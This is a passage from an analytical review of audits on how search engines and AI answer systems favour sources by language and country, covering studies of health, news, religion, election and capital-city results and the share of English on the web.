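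Translation could do a great deal of good, but only for sources that a system finds. When ChatGPT searches only in English for a Chinese question, as Jiang and colleagues often saw, it brings English sources to Chinese readers but does little for Chinese sources. Cheap translation has also put many poor pages on the web. According to research that Mitra and colleagues cite, the content that publishers machine-translate into less well-resourced languages is more often of low quality, probably because publishers want the advertising revenue.

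### The questions in dispute

Much of the quarrel depends on facts that these arguments assume but do not establish.

1. How large is the bias? If results differ only slightly from what searchers would choose for themselves, the sceptics can reasonably shrug. That is harder if whole countries read about themselves mainly through foreign sources.
2. What causes it? The contents of the web, the preferences of searchers, the ranking and the model could each produce the same skewed page. A change to the ranking would do little about pages that nobody has written.
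3. Do AI and concentration add to it? Some researchers fear a knowledge collapse, in which people come to rely on AI systems that repeat the most common views, while others expect translation to open up more sources. The fair comparison is with ordinary search, because AI isn't to blame for a fault that was already there.
4. Does it change people? The fears about persuasion and about whole cultures misunderstanding one another assume that readers believe what they find.
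5. What ought a system to show? Better measurements won't settle this one. Two people could agree on every fact about the drought results in Nairobi and still disagree, if one wants a search engine to give people what they ask for and the other wants it to show them what they would otherwise miss.

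## How ranked search results differ across countries and languages

Some auditors type the same question in several languages and measure how much the ranked results change. Their findings mostly support Luo and colleagues, who worry that search isolates each language community. Other auditors count the countries that the ranked pages come from, and their findings mostly support Jeanneney and Graham, who worry that a few rich countries dominate.

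### Changing the language of the search

Between March 2022 and February 2023, Luo and colleagues searched Google and YouTube in 12 European and Asian languages for 13 terms related to Buddhism, and others such as "liberalism" and "Iran". They set the location to the United States for every search and saved the titles of the top 50 websites on Google and the top 35 videos on YouTube. They machine-translated the titles into English, corrected the translations by hand, and scored how similar the titles were for each pair of languages.

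The score compares the words in two sets of titles and gives rare words more weight, as in term matching. It is 0 if the sets have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. For "Buddhism", the European languages scored about 0.6 or more with one another, but no two languages' titles were especially alike. For "karma in Buddhism", the European languages clustered at about 0.7, while the Asian languages had no clear cluster.

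Comparing the words in titles is a weak way to measure differences in what people read. Titles are only a few words long, and the method treats synonyms as different words, so "What is karma?" and "The law of moral cause and effect" would look unrelated. One unusually frequent word can raise all the scores, and Luo and colleagues warn against taking the numbers literally. The scores also need a baseline, because the results of two English searches, for "Buddhism" and "Buddhist religion", might differ a good deal too.

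The pages themselves are better evidence, although Luo and colleagues mostly give examples rather than counts. A search for "Buddhism" in Chinese returned government websites that set out Communist Party policy on monasteries. In Thai, one result was a Facebook page about the difference between Buddhism and ghost religion. For karma, the European results mostly defined the concept, while eight of the ten results on the first page in Vietnamese explained how to eliminate or neutralise it. Similar advice existed in English, but one such page, "18 Ways to Create Good Karma", ranked about 150th. So the difference can't come only from what people have published, though it may well reflect what English speakers want to know.

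For the Dalai Lama, the biography on the Nobel Prize website was among the top five results in English, French and German. It did not appear in Chinese, because the site has no Chinese version. Many of the Chinese results came from government domains, and most dealt with his disputes with Beijing. But Chinese speakers were sometimes better informed. Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan teacher who founded meditation centres in the West, had a reputation for alcoholism and promiscuity. The English results gave this less attention than his books and teaching, while the Chinese results included long articles about it.

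Results on political topics differed similarly by language. In March 2023, the top English results for "liberalism" contained very little criticism and never mentioned neoliberalism, which is usually a pejorative term. In nearly every Asian language tested, at least one result discussed neoliberalism.

YouTube's results had even less in common, and the European cluster disappeared. A Japanese video presented as an explanation of the differences between Buddhist schools covered only Japanese schools. None of the top 20 Chinese videos about the Dalai Lama focused on his teaching.

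Luo and colleagues think that results for technical terms such as "Jacobian matrix" and "automatic differentiation" hardly varied because the terms have fixed definitions and short histories, and because only experts write about them. They had trouble finding other terms with such consistent results. Even "solar system" varied, with some Vietnamese results about solar panels and solar-powered water systems. They count this as language bias, but it looks more like an ambiguous translation, a risk in any audit that translates its queries. In a 2024 Harvard Gazette interview, *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*, Luo also accepted that filtering by language can be neutral or useful for practical questions such as visa requirements.

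The researchers' comparison of Google with two early chatbots is now only of historical interest. They asked the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT who Amitabha Buddha was, in several languages, and got almost identical answers that resembled Google's English results. When they asked for a story about karma, little changed between languages except the characters' names. The version then built into Bing searched the web in the language of the question. Its answers differed between languages by only a few words, but those words could matter. For example, it called Buddhism "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai.

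### Language matters more than location

The headline of the Gazette interview is misleading, because Luo and colleagues never changed the searcher's location. Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016) compared countries as well as languages in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results*. They ran image searches for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in the official languages of 42 countries on Google and 22 on Bing. They requested 100 images per search and kept those in which a program detected exactly one face, about 17,000 in all.

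Pictures don't need translating, so this design avoids the main weakness of comparing titles. To recognise copies of different sizes, a program shrank each picture to 9 by 8 grey pixels and recorded whether each pixel was brighter than the one beside it, which produced a 64-bit fingerprint. The researchers then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the fingerprints for each pair of countries.

Countries that shared a language had many image results in common, while countries with different languages had almost none. On this evidence, moving from Spain to Mexico would change the images much less than moving from Spain to Portugal. Three queries about women's looks are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the pattern was strong enough for the researchers to identify the language groups easily.

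Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, tested how location and language settings affect search results. In spring 2024 they ran automated browsers on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, through connections in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. They used 27 queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict, such as "Gaza tunnels", and 27 on everyday subjects, such as "how to tie a tie". Some browsers differed only in location, while others also had their language set to Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English. Most of the queries were in English, so the experiment tested the browser's language rather than the query's.

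Their measure, rank-biased overlap, gives most weight to the top of the list. It is a weighted average of the share of pages that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on. The share at depth *d* has a weight of (1 − *p*)*p*^(*d*−1). Damião and colleagues set *p* to 0.7, which gives weights of 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147 to the first three depths. If two lists are identical except that their top two results are swapped, their Jaccard overlap is 1, but their rank-biased overlap is 0.7 because their first results differ.

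On Google, changing only the location made no significant difference to the results after correction for multiple comparisons, but changing the browser's language as well made a clear difference for both kinds of query. On DuckDuckGo, changing the location alone made a difference, while on Yahoo neither change had a significant effect. Google's results also shifted if a browser had visited 20 news pages beforehand, although Google says it personalises results only for people with an account. Audits that use browsers with no history may therefore understate how much results vary between real people.

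Damião and colleagues conclude that results vary more for searches about the conflict than for everyday ones, but their statistical tests give this little support. Of 18 comparisons between the two kinds of query, only one remained significant after correction, and it involved browsers in the same place. However, the tests used at most 27 queries of each kind, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

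They also had GPT-4o and paid human raters judge whether the news articles in the results favoured one side. By both methods, pro-Palestinian articles were less common in the top three results on Google and DuckDuckGo than in the results as a whole, and the difference was especially large in Israel. But the human raters rated many articles that GPT-4o considered neutral as pro-Israel, so the figures are weak evidence that people in each country see their own side's view.

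### Countries that share a language

If the language of a query largely determines the results, sites from countries that share a language compete for the same places on the page. Magno and colleagues repeated their searches for English- and Spanish-speaking countries using only images from sites with each country's own domain ending. The results for different countries then barely overlapped, so these countries had plenty of images of their own. For Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, the share of black women rose in almost every search, according to face-analysis software. Ordinary searches in these three countries therefore showed women who looked less like the local population than the women on local sites did.

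*Search Engines as “Globalizing Machines”* (Kravets, 2024) describes a similar imbalance in Spanish-language results. In a study published in 2013, Richard Rogers searched Google for "diversity" in Spain and 18 Latin American countries. Sites from Spain appeared regularly in the Latin American results, but no Latin American sites appeared in Spain's.

Kravets also reports that Paramita, Orphanou and colleagues (2021) measured localness in image searches about Covid-19 by counting the local websites among the top 30 results.

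| Searcher's country | Language of query | Local websites |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Italian | 93% |
| Germany | German | 79% |
| Spain | Spanish | 72% |
| Great Britain | English | 42% |
| Italy | English | 11% |

An Italian who switched to English lost nearly all the local sites. The order of the other rows probably reflects how many countries use each language. Few places outside Italy publish much in Italian, while Britain shares English with the United States and dozens of other countries. A low score can mean that a country has few prominent sites or that its sites compete with many others in the same language, so Britain's 42% doesn't necessarily mean that it is less prominent online than Italy.

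Kravets's own audit examined Google results about the August 2020 presidential election in Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko had been in power since 1994. From June to October, a program searched the Belarusian version of Google every day through local connections. It used 21 phrases about the election and the candidates, each in Russian and in Belarusian, and saved the top ten results. This produced 50,400 results from 295 websites, which Kravets and a second coder classified by origin and political affiliation.

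Even for a national election in Belarus, most search results were foreign, at 63% for Russian queries and 54% for Belarusian ones. The difference between languages was much larger for sites affiliated with Russia's ruling elite, which made up 23% of the results for Russian queries but only 4% for Belarusian ones. Nearly all results were in the language of the query. Since 71% of Belarusians mainly use Russian, most people probably saw the results with more Kremlin-affiliated sites.

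These percentages depend on a broad definition of "foreign". Kravets classified the Belarusian edition of the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* as Russian because Russia sponsors it, and Radio Liberty's site for Belarus as Western because the United States funds it. An auditor who went by web addresses would have classified the newspaper as local, since its address is Belarusian. The foreign share therefore isn't comparable with the figures for Italy or Britain.

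Not every foreign source threatened Belarusians' own voice. Belarusian state media barely covered the opposition, and state sites supplied only 0.2% of the results about opposition candidates. Independent Belarusian sites supplied 38% and Western broadcasters 34%. Kravets argues that Google acted as a "democratizing machine" by showing people what their government kept out of the traditional media. But Kremlin-affiliated sites made up 23% of the results for Lukashenko, compared with 13% for his opponents. These findings come from one election. Kravets thinks they may apply to other countries near Russia where many people speak Russian, but calls for more research to confirm it.

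### Who describes the world's capitals

The broadest evidence of dominance comes from a study of capital cities by Ballatore, Graham and Sen. As Caitlin Dempsey describes in *Digital Hegemony*, they searched for each of 188 capitals on google.com and on the country's own version of Google, where one existed. They searched in English and the local languages ("Rome" and "Roma", for instance) and varied the time and place of the searches. They collected 33,736 result addresses, or about 180 per capital.

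American producers supplied over half of the first page of results for 61 countries, nearly a third of the total. The count treats Wikipedia as American because it is based in the United States, although people all over the world write it. Graham reports that American content dominated even without Wikipedia, but doesn't say how many of the 61 countries would still be above half. Searching in English may also have raised the American share, since a Cambodian who searches for Phnom Penh in Khmer might see more local results than someone who searches in English.

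In Africa, only eight countries supplied most of the results about their own capitals. South Africa, Tunisia and Madagascar had some of the continent's highest scores, according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. Madagascar, Burkina Faso, Tanzania and Tajikistan were the only low-income countries where most results were local.

The results for Copenhagen and Accra each came from six countries, five of them in the Global North. But Denmark is itself in the Global North and Ghana is not, so Danes who look up their capital read accounts mostly from countries about as wealthy as their own, while Ghanaians read accounts mostly from much richer ones.

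Ballatore and colleagues then used regression to estimate how well each of several factors predicts the localness of a country's results when the others stay constant. The factors included economic development, internet connectivity and scientific publishing, which they used as a stand-in for the publishing industry in general. Wealth and connectivity weren't enough to explain localness. Scientific publishing was the strongest predictor, and Graham and his co-authors describe it as "fairly strong". The impact of a country's papers, measured by h-index, predicted localness better than the number of papers did. A country has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each.

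Research papers themselves probably don't push hotel guides and city websites up the rankings. Graham suggests that societies that produce good research also tend to produce prominent websites. The h-index may also partly measure the use of English, since researchers tend to publish in that language. A comparison of fewer than 200 countries can't easily separate these explanations, or show that spending more on universities would make a country more visible. It does suggest that faster internet connections alone won't give poorer countries much more influence over how Google describes them.

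Searches for capital cities may not be typical of other searches either. Ballatore and colleagues found a visible Russian effect only in the results about Kyrgyzstan, but Kravets later found many Russian sites in search results about Belarusian elections. Someone who relied on searches for "Minsk" could have missed Russia's influence on results about Belarus.

### Different search engines in the same language

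People who search in the same language may still see very different pages if they use different search engines. *The business and politics of search engines* (2014) compared 6,320 results from Baidu and Google for 316 popular internet events in China, which works out to ten from each engine per event. Only 6.8% overlapped, so two lists of ten had about one link in common on average.

Commercial rivalry explains part of the gap. Baidu has an encyclopedia and rarely linked to its competitors, Hudong Baike and the Chinese Wikipedia, which were much more prominent on Google. Censorship affected both engines. Google had moved its servers from mainland China to Hong Kong, and China's national filter, the Great Firewall, blocked its results wholesale, while Baidu's filtering was subtler. Google's results were at least as likely as Baidu's to be inaccessible to searchers in China.

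China's politics alone can't account for the difference. Magno and colleagues compared Google and Bing images for the same query and country and found an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the query. When many items are suitable, two engines can easily return different ones without either list being more biased than the other.

The Baidu results are more than a decade old. The closest recent comparison, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, covers the two engines' Chinese AI Overviews but not their ranked links. It found a Jaccard overlap of 0.032 between the websites the Overviews cited in summer 2026.

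### Isolation between languages, dominance within them

Neither concern, isolation or American dominance, fits every country. Localness is high for Italians who search in Italian, but it is low in much of Africa, and foreign sites outnumbered local ones even in results about a Belarusian election. In Vietnamese results for Buddhism, large Vietnamese organisations were prominent, rather than American sources.

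The audits therefore support the view that language communities are isolated from one another, and that some countries' sources dominate the results within a shared language. Isolation is probably the larger concern for speakers of Italian, Japanese or Vietnamese. Dominance matters more to people in Africa, Latin America and the countries around Russia who search in the language of a richer or more powerful country. Americans are isolated too, because most of what they see comes from their own country, whose sources also dominate results elsewhere.

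The evidence is much stronger for differences in sources than for differences in views. Most of these auditors counted links, images or websites. Luo and colleagues examined the content of pages, but only selectively, and human and machine raters disagreed about the articles on Israel and Palestine.

Several independent teams have confirmed that results follow the language of the query. Magno and colleagues found this for images in 2016, and Paramita, Kravets and Luo, each working with others, later found it with other topics and methods. Nobody seems to have repeated the capital-city study, so the figure of 61 countries describes Google as it was about ten years ago. The newest of these audits, by Damião and colleagues, dates from spring 2024. Luo noted the same year that machine translation might have made the language filter unnecessary.

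*CocoonBench* (2026), a test for AI search agents, offers a recent sign that the filter still matters. It includes only questions whose answers did not appear in the titles, snippets or addresses of Google results when searched separately in Chinese, English and any other language needed for the answer. Because the questions were selected for this property, the test can't show how often ordinary searchers run into the same barrier.

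## Which countries and languages AI answers cite

Like ranked search results, AI answers mostly cite pages in the language of the query and favour a few of the countries where it is spoken. Some assistants also use English pages to answer questions asked in Hindi or Russian, though how much they do so varies by product. The usual way of counting local sources underestimates how well some countries are served.

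### Health questions in twelve countries

Zha and Chang took the ten most popular searches on each of 12 health topics, from hypertension to acupuncture. In May 2026 they sent these 120 queries to Google in English, with the location set to each of 11 countries, and repeated them in another language for Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. They also sent Chinese versions to Baidu. This produced 1,920 responses in four languages, with 11,944 citations.

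A source counted as Indian if its address ended in ".in", as Nigerian if it ended in ".ng", and so on. American sites rarely use a national ending, so for the United States the researchers counted ".gov" and ".edu" addresses and four well-known institutions, such as the Mayo Clinic.

| Country | Local share, English queries | Local share, other language |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2% | – |
| United Kingdom | 41.3% | – |
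| United States | 33.7% | – |
| Canada | 27.7% | – |
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Norway | 8.5% | – |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| India | 2.3% | – |
| Nigeria | 0.2% | – |

When Australians ask Google about diabetes in English, nearly half of the sources they see are Australian, while for Nigerians who type the same words, about one source in 500 is Nigerian by this count. People in Singapore, Norway, India and Nigeria were much more likely to see American or international institutions than their own.

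Switching from English to another language multiplied the local share by 3.5 in Japan and Singapore, 9 in Malaysia and 13.5 in South Korea. The larger multiples mostly reflect lower starting points, since Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea all ended up at around 40%. Zha and Chang describe the second language as each country's official or main native one, but they list translations only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They presumably used Chinese in Malaysia, where the national language is Malay, so the result for Malay might be quite different.

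An American hospital's page on blood pressure will often serve a Nigerian reader well. Foreign sources are less useful when the answer depends on local law, as with abortion, or on what a country's health service offers.

### What web addresses miss

A second health audit shows that national domain endings can be misleading. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview. They translated three questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three questions were how doctors diagnose depression, what help there is for people with suicidal thoughts, and which sources on mental health are most trustworthy. In June and July 2026, annotators in the United States asked each product every question ten times, half of them with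 a request to list sources, and copied every link by hand.

On the three translated questions, English answers averaged 12.3 citations and answers in other languages averaged 9.2, ranging from 11.2 in Spanish to 7.1 in Twi. Much of the gap came from answers without any citations. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google's AI Overview gave no citations in 30% of the Hindi tests. Perplexity varied much less, averaging between 8.6 and 10.2 citations in every language.

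Nguyen and colleagues first counted links with the national ending (such as .jp) of a country where people speak the language of the question. These made up 38.0% of links for Japanese and Spanish together, 20.8% for Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. The amount of text in a language does not fully explain these differences. Japanese scored 77.3%, while Spanish scored 11.3%, slightly less than Hindi, even though the endings of more than twenty countries counted for Spanish.

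The researchers then added pages on other sites whose addresses indicated the right language. One example is the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site.

| Language of question | National ending | National ending or page in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
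| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |

The Japanese figure hardly changed, because Japanese institutions publish so much themselves. The figure for Twi rose fifteenfold. More than a third of the links apparently lead to Twi pages, though the annotators did not check what was on them. Counting only national domain endings would have suggested that Twi speakers get almost no sources in their own language.

However, a page from Washington translated into Spanish still contains what Americans chose to include. The second column therefore shows whether people can read their sources, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone in their country wrote them. Much of the Ukrainian material likewise came from foreign governments that had produced it for refugees.

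The annotators' location complicates this further. An American helpline is the right answer for a Spanish speaker in Boston with suicidal thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues note that such pages may suit Spanish speakers elsewhere less well, but their audit can't show what someone in Bogotá would have seen.

The low Indian and Nigerian shares in Zha and Chang's study have a different flaw. They leave out local sources whose web addresses lack a national ending, while translated pages are hardly an issue because those queries were in English. The *Hindustan Times*, a large Indian newspaper, has a ".com" address, for example, and so does YouTube, whatever country a video comes from. MedSurge India was one of the YouTube channels that Google's overviews cited most, but none of its 28 citations could count as Indian.

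The figures of 2.3% for India and 0.2% for Nigeria are therefore minimums. They can't be adjusted using the corrected figures for Twi and Spanish, which measure language rather than country. Even if Nigeria's true share were twenty times higher, it would be only 4%, less than half of Norway's. India's position is much less certain. If nine out of ten Indian sources had an international address, the true share would be 23%, not far below Canada's. The American figure is also too low because it omits commercial sites such as WebMD, so Australia's lead over the United States may not be real.

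### English sources for other languages' news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, looked at which sources chatbots use for the day's news. For 14 days in February 2026, they took stories from six BBC services (US and Canada, French-speaking Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). A language model turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions in the original languages. The researchers put every question to six models with web search on, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

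English Wikipedia was the most cited site overall, although only one of the six sets of questions was in English. Nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English; the other was Turkey's Anadolu Agency. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations and Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language outlet, received 2.2%. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet.

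The Russian comparison covers only two English sites and one Russian site, which together account for less than 8% of citations. Hundreds of Russian outlets with tiny shares could make up most of the rest. The top of the list leans towards English, but these figures don't show that a Russian speaker gets mostly English sources.

Two features of the test may also have exaggerated the lean. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, and a Hindi speaker in Delhi might get more Indian sources. Three of the models almost never cited the BBC, probably because it restricts AI companies' crawlers. Those models had to get the facts from somewhere other than the Hindi or Russian BBC page that the question came from.

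The models answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Suzgun and colleagues think that English pages caused some of the Hindi mistakes. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but English maritime sources put it at 10% to 12%, and the model's answer matched those. The Hindi questions were also harder, because more of them were about local stories, but this explained only part of the gap.

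Russian answers, by contrast, were about 90% accurate even though English sites topped their source list. So relying on English pages doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong. It can still affect whose account of an event readers get, which a multiple-choice test of facts isn't designed to detect.

Wikipedia is also prominent in answers about companies. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, analysed 131,514 citations from answers about 66 brands in 12 European languages. Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of the languages, where its share of citations ranged from 3.7% in Polish to 5.7% in Finnish. In Lithuanian, a local business newspaper came first. Żatuchin combined all of Wikipedia's language editions, so the Finnish answers may well have cited Finnish articles. Suzgun and colleagues counted each edition separately, so their result is much better evidence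 of a lean towards English.

A national domain ending can make a source look more local than it is, and ".com" can make one look less local. For example, randstad.pl is the Polish site of a Dutch company. It was one of four recruitment sites that together received 637 citations in a separate set of Polish data, more than twice as many as Polish Wikipedia. Żatuchin picked the four after seeing the data, so the comparison with Wikipedia doesn't mean much in itself.

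### Differences between products

The choice of AI assistant can affect which websites are cited as much as the choice of language does. In 2025, Chen and colleagues translated 100 English questions about consumer products, such as which laptops are best, into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. They put both the originals and the translations to Google and four AI systems, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the websites each system used for the English version and for each translation.

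The overlap between the sites Google used in different languages was mostly between 0 and 0.1. GPT-4o's overlap was close to zero, so it used almost entirely different sites in each language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much higher overlap in every product category, and its sources for the translated questions were in English far more often than Google's were. GPT-4o and Perplexity used more sites in the language of the question than Google did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly evenly split.

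A German shopper would therefore have had a complaint about Claude similar to Jeanneney's, and one about GPT-4o similar to that of Luo, Puett and Smith. Google was also inconsistent, with more than three-quarters of its results for Japanese questions in Japanese, but more than three-quarters of those for Chinese questions in English.

Those models are long out of date, and newer versions may behave quite differently. Jiang and colleagues saw Chinese-language searches drop between two versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that a provider can change which countries' pages its users see by releasing a new model.

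In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, changing the language changed the websites in AI answers about as much as changing the provider. The websites in Google's Chinese and English overviews had a Jaccard overlap of 0.034, about as low as the overlap between Google and Baidu in Chinese. When both language and provider differed, the overlap fell to 0.008. The paper also reports that the answers themselves were fairly similar, with median scores between 0.70 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. These scores could easily hide differences in emphasis, because the software read only the beginning of longer answers and two answers to the same question are bound to have a lot in common.

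The answers did differ on traditional Chinese medicine. Zha and Chang had a language model rate the overviews, and it scored Baidu's as more supportive of such treatments than Google's. Baidu's also carried clearer safety warnings. Google often showed no overview for these queries.

### Providers' own sites

Providers cite their own platforms heavily. YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the most cited site in Google's American health overviews, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the World Health Organization. Nguyen and colleagues put the same English questions to three products. YouTube received 7.7% of citations in Google's overviews, while all social and video sites together received no more than 1.5% in either ChatGPT or Perplexity. This difference suggests that the popularity of health videos may not fully explain how often Google cites YouTube.

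On Baidu, the independent medical site Bohe was cited most for health queries, followed by Baidu's encyclopedia and other Baidu services. Baidu's own sites dominated for the more general queries used to compare it with Google. For those queries, one website received 27.1% of all Baidu's citations, while the most cited website in Google's Chinese overviews received 6.6%.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures this preference more directly by comparing how often an assistant cites its owner's sites with how often other assistants cite the same sites.

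| Assistant | Owner | Citations to owner's sites | Compared with other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 times as high |
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 times as high |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 times as high |

Other assistants gave each group of sites only about 2% of their citations, so popularity can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from access rather than favouritism, because a company can always search its own platforms but may block rivals from doing so. Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao, for instance, appeared only in Wenxin's answers.

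Zha and Chang suspect that AI Overviews favour the search company's own sites more than ranked results do, but they did not collect ranked results to check. Search engines favoured their own sites before AI answers existed. In a 2014 study that Zha and Chang cite, 32% of Baidu's ranked results led to Baidu's own sites, compared with 8% of Google's.

The three YouTube channels that Google's health overviews cited most all belong to American hospital systems, so favouring YouTube partly means favouring American sources. Chinese assistants rarely cited the English-language sites in the study, apart from technical ones such as GitHub. Their users seem to be at much greater risk of isolation from English-language sources than of Western dominance.

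### Separating language from location

Many of these audits changed the language or the location, but not both. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, combined the two. They wrote questions about 1,901 news events from spring 2025 in nine Latin American countries, and asked each one as four kinds of user:

| User | Location | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Country of the event | Spanish, Portuguese or French |
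| Tourist | Country of the event | English |
| Diaspora | United States | Spanish, Portuguese or French |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

They also identified local sources more carefully than Zha and Chang. If an outlet's web address had no country ending, they looked up where its owner had registered it, and if that failed, where most of its visitors came from. They classified the 500 most common news sites by hand, which covered 84% of the news sources.

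For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets in search engines' ranked results were domestic. The share was lower for all four language models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity). For the other users, some models returned a larger domestic share than the search engines and others a smaller one. AI search therefore made the shortage of local news somewhat worse for local users, but most of that shortage already existed in ordinary search. Google returned the fewest domestic outlets of the three search engines, and when Kerche and colleagues compared the models with Google alone, GPT-4o mini was not significantly worse.

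Differences between countries were larger than differences between AI and search. Domestic outlets averaged more than half of the total only in Brazil and Argentina. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how often each system relied on the same outlets. They calculated the probability that two outlets, picked at random from different responses, would be the same. The "effective number of outlets" is 1 divided by that probability, so a 1-in-100 chance of a match gives an effective number of 100. For English questions about a single country's news, every model had a lower effective number than the search engines. In the local language the results were mixed, and Grok 3 had a higher number than the search engines. Google showed locals less variety than foreigners, with effective numbers of 76.5 and 124 across all nine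 countries.

All four models were old by the time the study appeared, and the researchers used them through programming interfaces, which can differ greatly from the products people use. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cited only 31 sites through its programming interface, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Across the three companies, the share of links with a Spanish-speaking country's domain ending was 28.4% through the interfaces and 11.3% in the products. The gap of 3.6 to 11.6 points might therefore be larger or smaller for someone who uses the ChatGPT app in Lima.

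Even so, the audits together show that language and location both matter. Language alone can bring in local sources. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators were in the United States, yet more than three-quarters of the links for their Japanese questions had Japanese addresses. In Zha and Chang's study, changing the language while keeping the location the same at least tripled the share of local sources.

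In Zha and Chang's English queries, Google must have adjusted its sources to the user's country. Australian sources made up 48% of citations in Australia, British sources 41% in Britain, and American sources 34% in the United States. These shares add up to 123%, which would be impossible if every country had received much the same citations. But the adjustment did far more for Australians than for Nigerians.

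Language may largely determine the pool of pages an AI system draws on, and location may then favour the user's own country within that pool. This works well for Japanese speakers because nearly all the pages in their pool come from one country. It works for Australians because Australia has many prominent sites in English. Spanish speakers in Latin America can usually read their sources, but those sources often come from another country. People who ask in Twi, Nepali or Hindi more often get no citations, or sources in another language.

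The lean towards foreign sources is probably largest for people who search in English from countries with few prominent sites, and Nigeria is the clearest example. A South Korean who gets hardly any local health sources in English can switch to Korean, where 36% of the sources are local. English is Nigeria's official language, so most Nigerians have no such alternative. None of these audits tested Yoruba or Hausa, but the results for Twi give little reason to expect many Nigerian sources in either.

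## Why English-language and US sources are favoured

Only about one in 500 of the health sources that Google cited for searchers in Nigeria was Nigerian, and Zha and Chang could not tell why. Nigerians may have published too little, search engines may overlook what they publish, or language models may have learned to favour English or American text. All three could be true, because they affect different stages between publishing a source and citing it in an answer.

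### What people publish

English accounts for about half of the web by one estimate and a fifth by another. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, found in September that 49.5% of sites with a known language used English, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages online, puts English at only 20% of web pages in its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026). The Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* reports that about 16% of the world's population speaks English. English's share of the web is therefore about three times its share of speakers by the first estimate, but only a quarter larger by the second.

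The counts differ mainly in how they treat multilingual sites. In the *MAIN Project*, OBDILCI suspects that W3Techs gives each site a single language and picks English whenever the site offers it. Suppose five sites publish only in Hindi, and five others each have English, French, German and Spanish versions. Counting one language per site in this way would give English 50% (five of ten sites), while counting every language version would give it 20% (five of 25).

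Neither figure deserves much confidence. W3Techs publishes only part of its method, so OBDILCI can't confirm its suspicion. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), German falls from 6.0% of sites in January 2019 to 2.0% in 2022, then returns to 5.9% by 2026. The real share surely did not change that much. OBDILCI directly measures mainly the million most visited sites, so its figure for the whole web is an estimate, with a range of 19% to 26%. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* still put English at nearly half of all web addresses.

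| Language | Share of pages, whole web (estimate) | Share of pages, million most visited sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Chinese | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Hindi | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| German | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| Bengali | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Italian | 1.0% | 4.1% |

If OBDILCI is right, the shortage of Hindi and Bengali pages is partly a shortage of pages on popular sites. Hindi's share of the most visited sites is a fifth of its share of the whole web, while German's is three times its share of the whole web. A search engine that favours popular sites would therefore show a smaller share of Hindi pages than the web contains. OBDILCI cautions that the list of most visited sites leans towards European languages, so some of this contrast comes from the list.

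The text used to train AI models can be more heavily English than the web. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, cite a figure of 93% English for the training data of earlier GPT models. That figure dates from 2020, when W3Techs put English at 57% of websites, so the developers' choice of text must have added to the imbalance. Companies rarely publish the language mix for their newest models.

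Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive of the web is a major source of training data, gives some idea of what is available now. In a 2026 crawl, 122 languages each had less than 0.1% of the pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* adds up their speakers, but the total is rough because it lists speaker numbers for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl has asked volunteers for help, and by September 2025, 67 people had supplied over 4,700 addresses of non-English pages for its crawler to start from.

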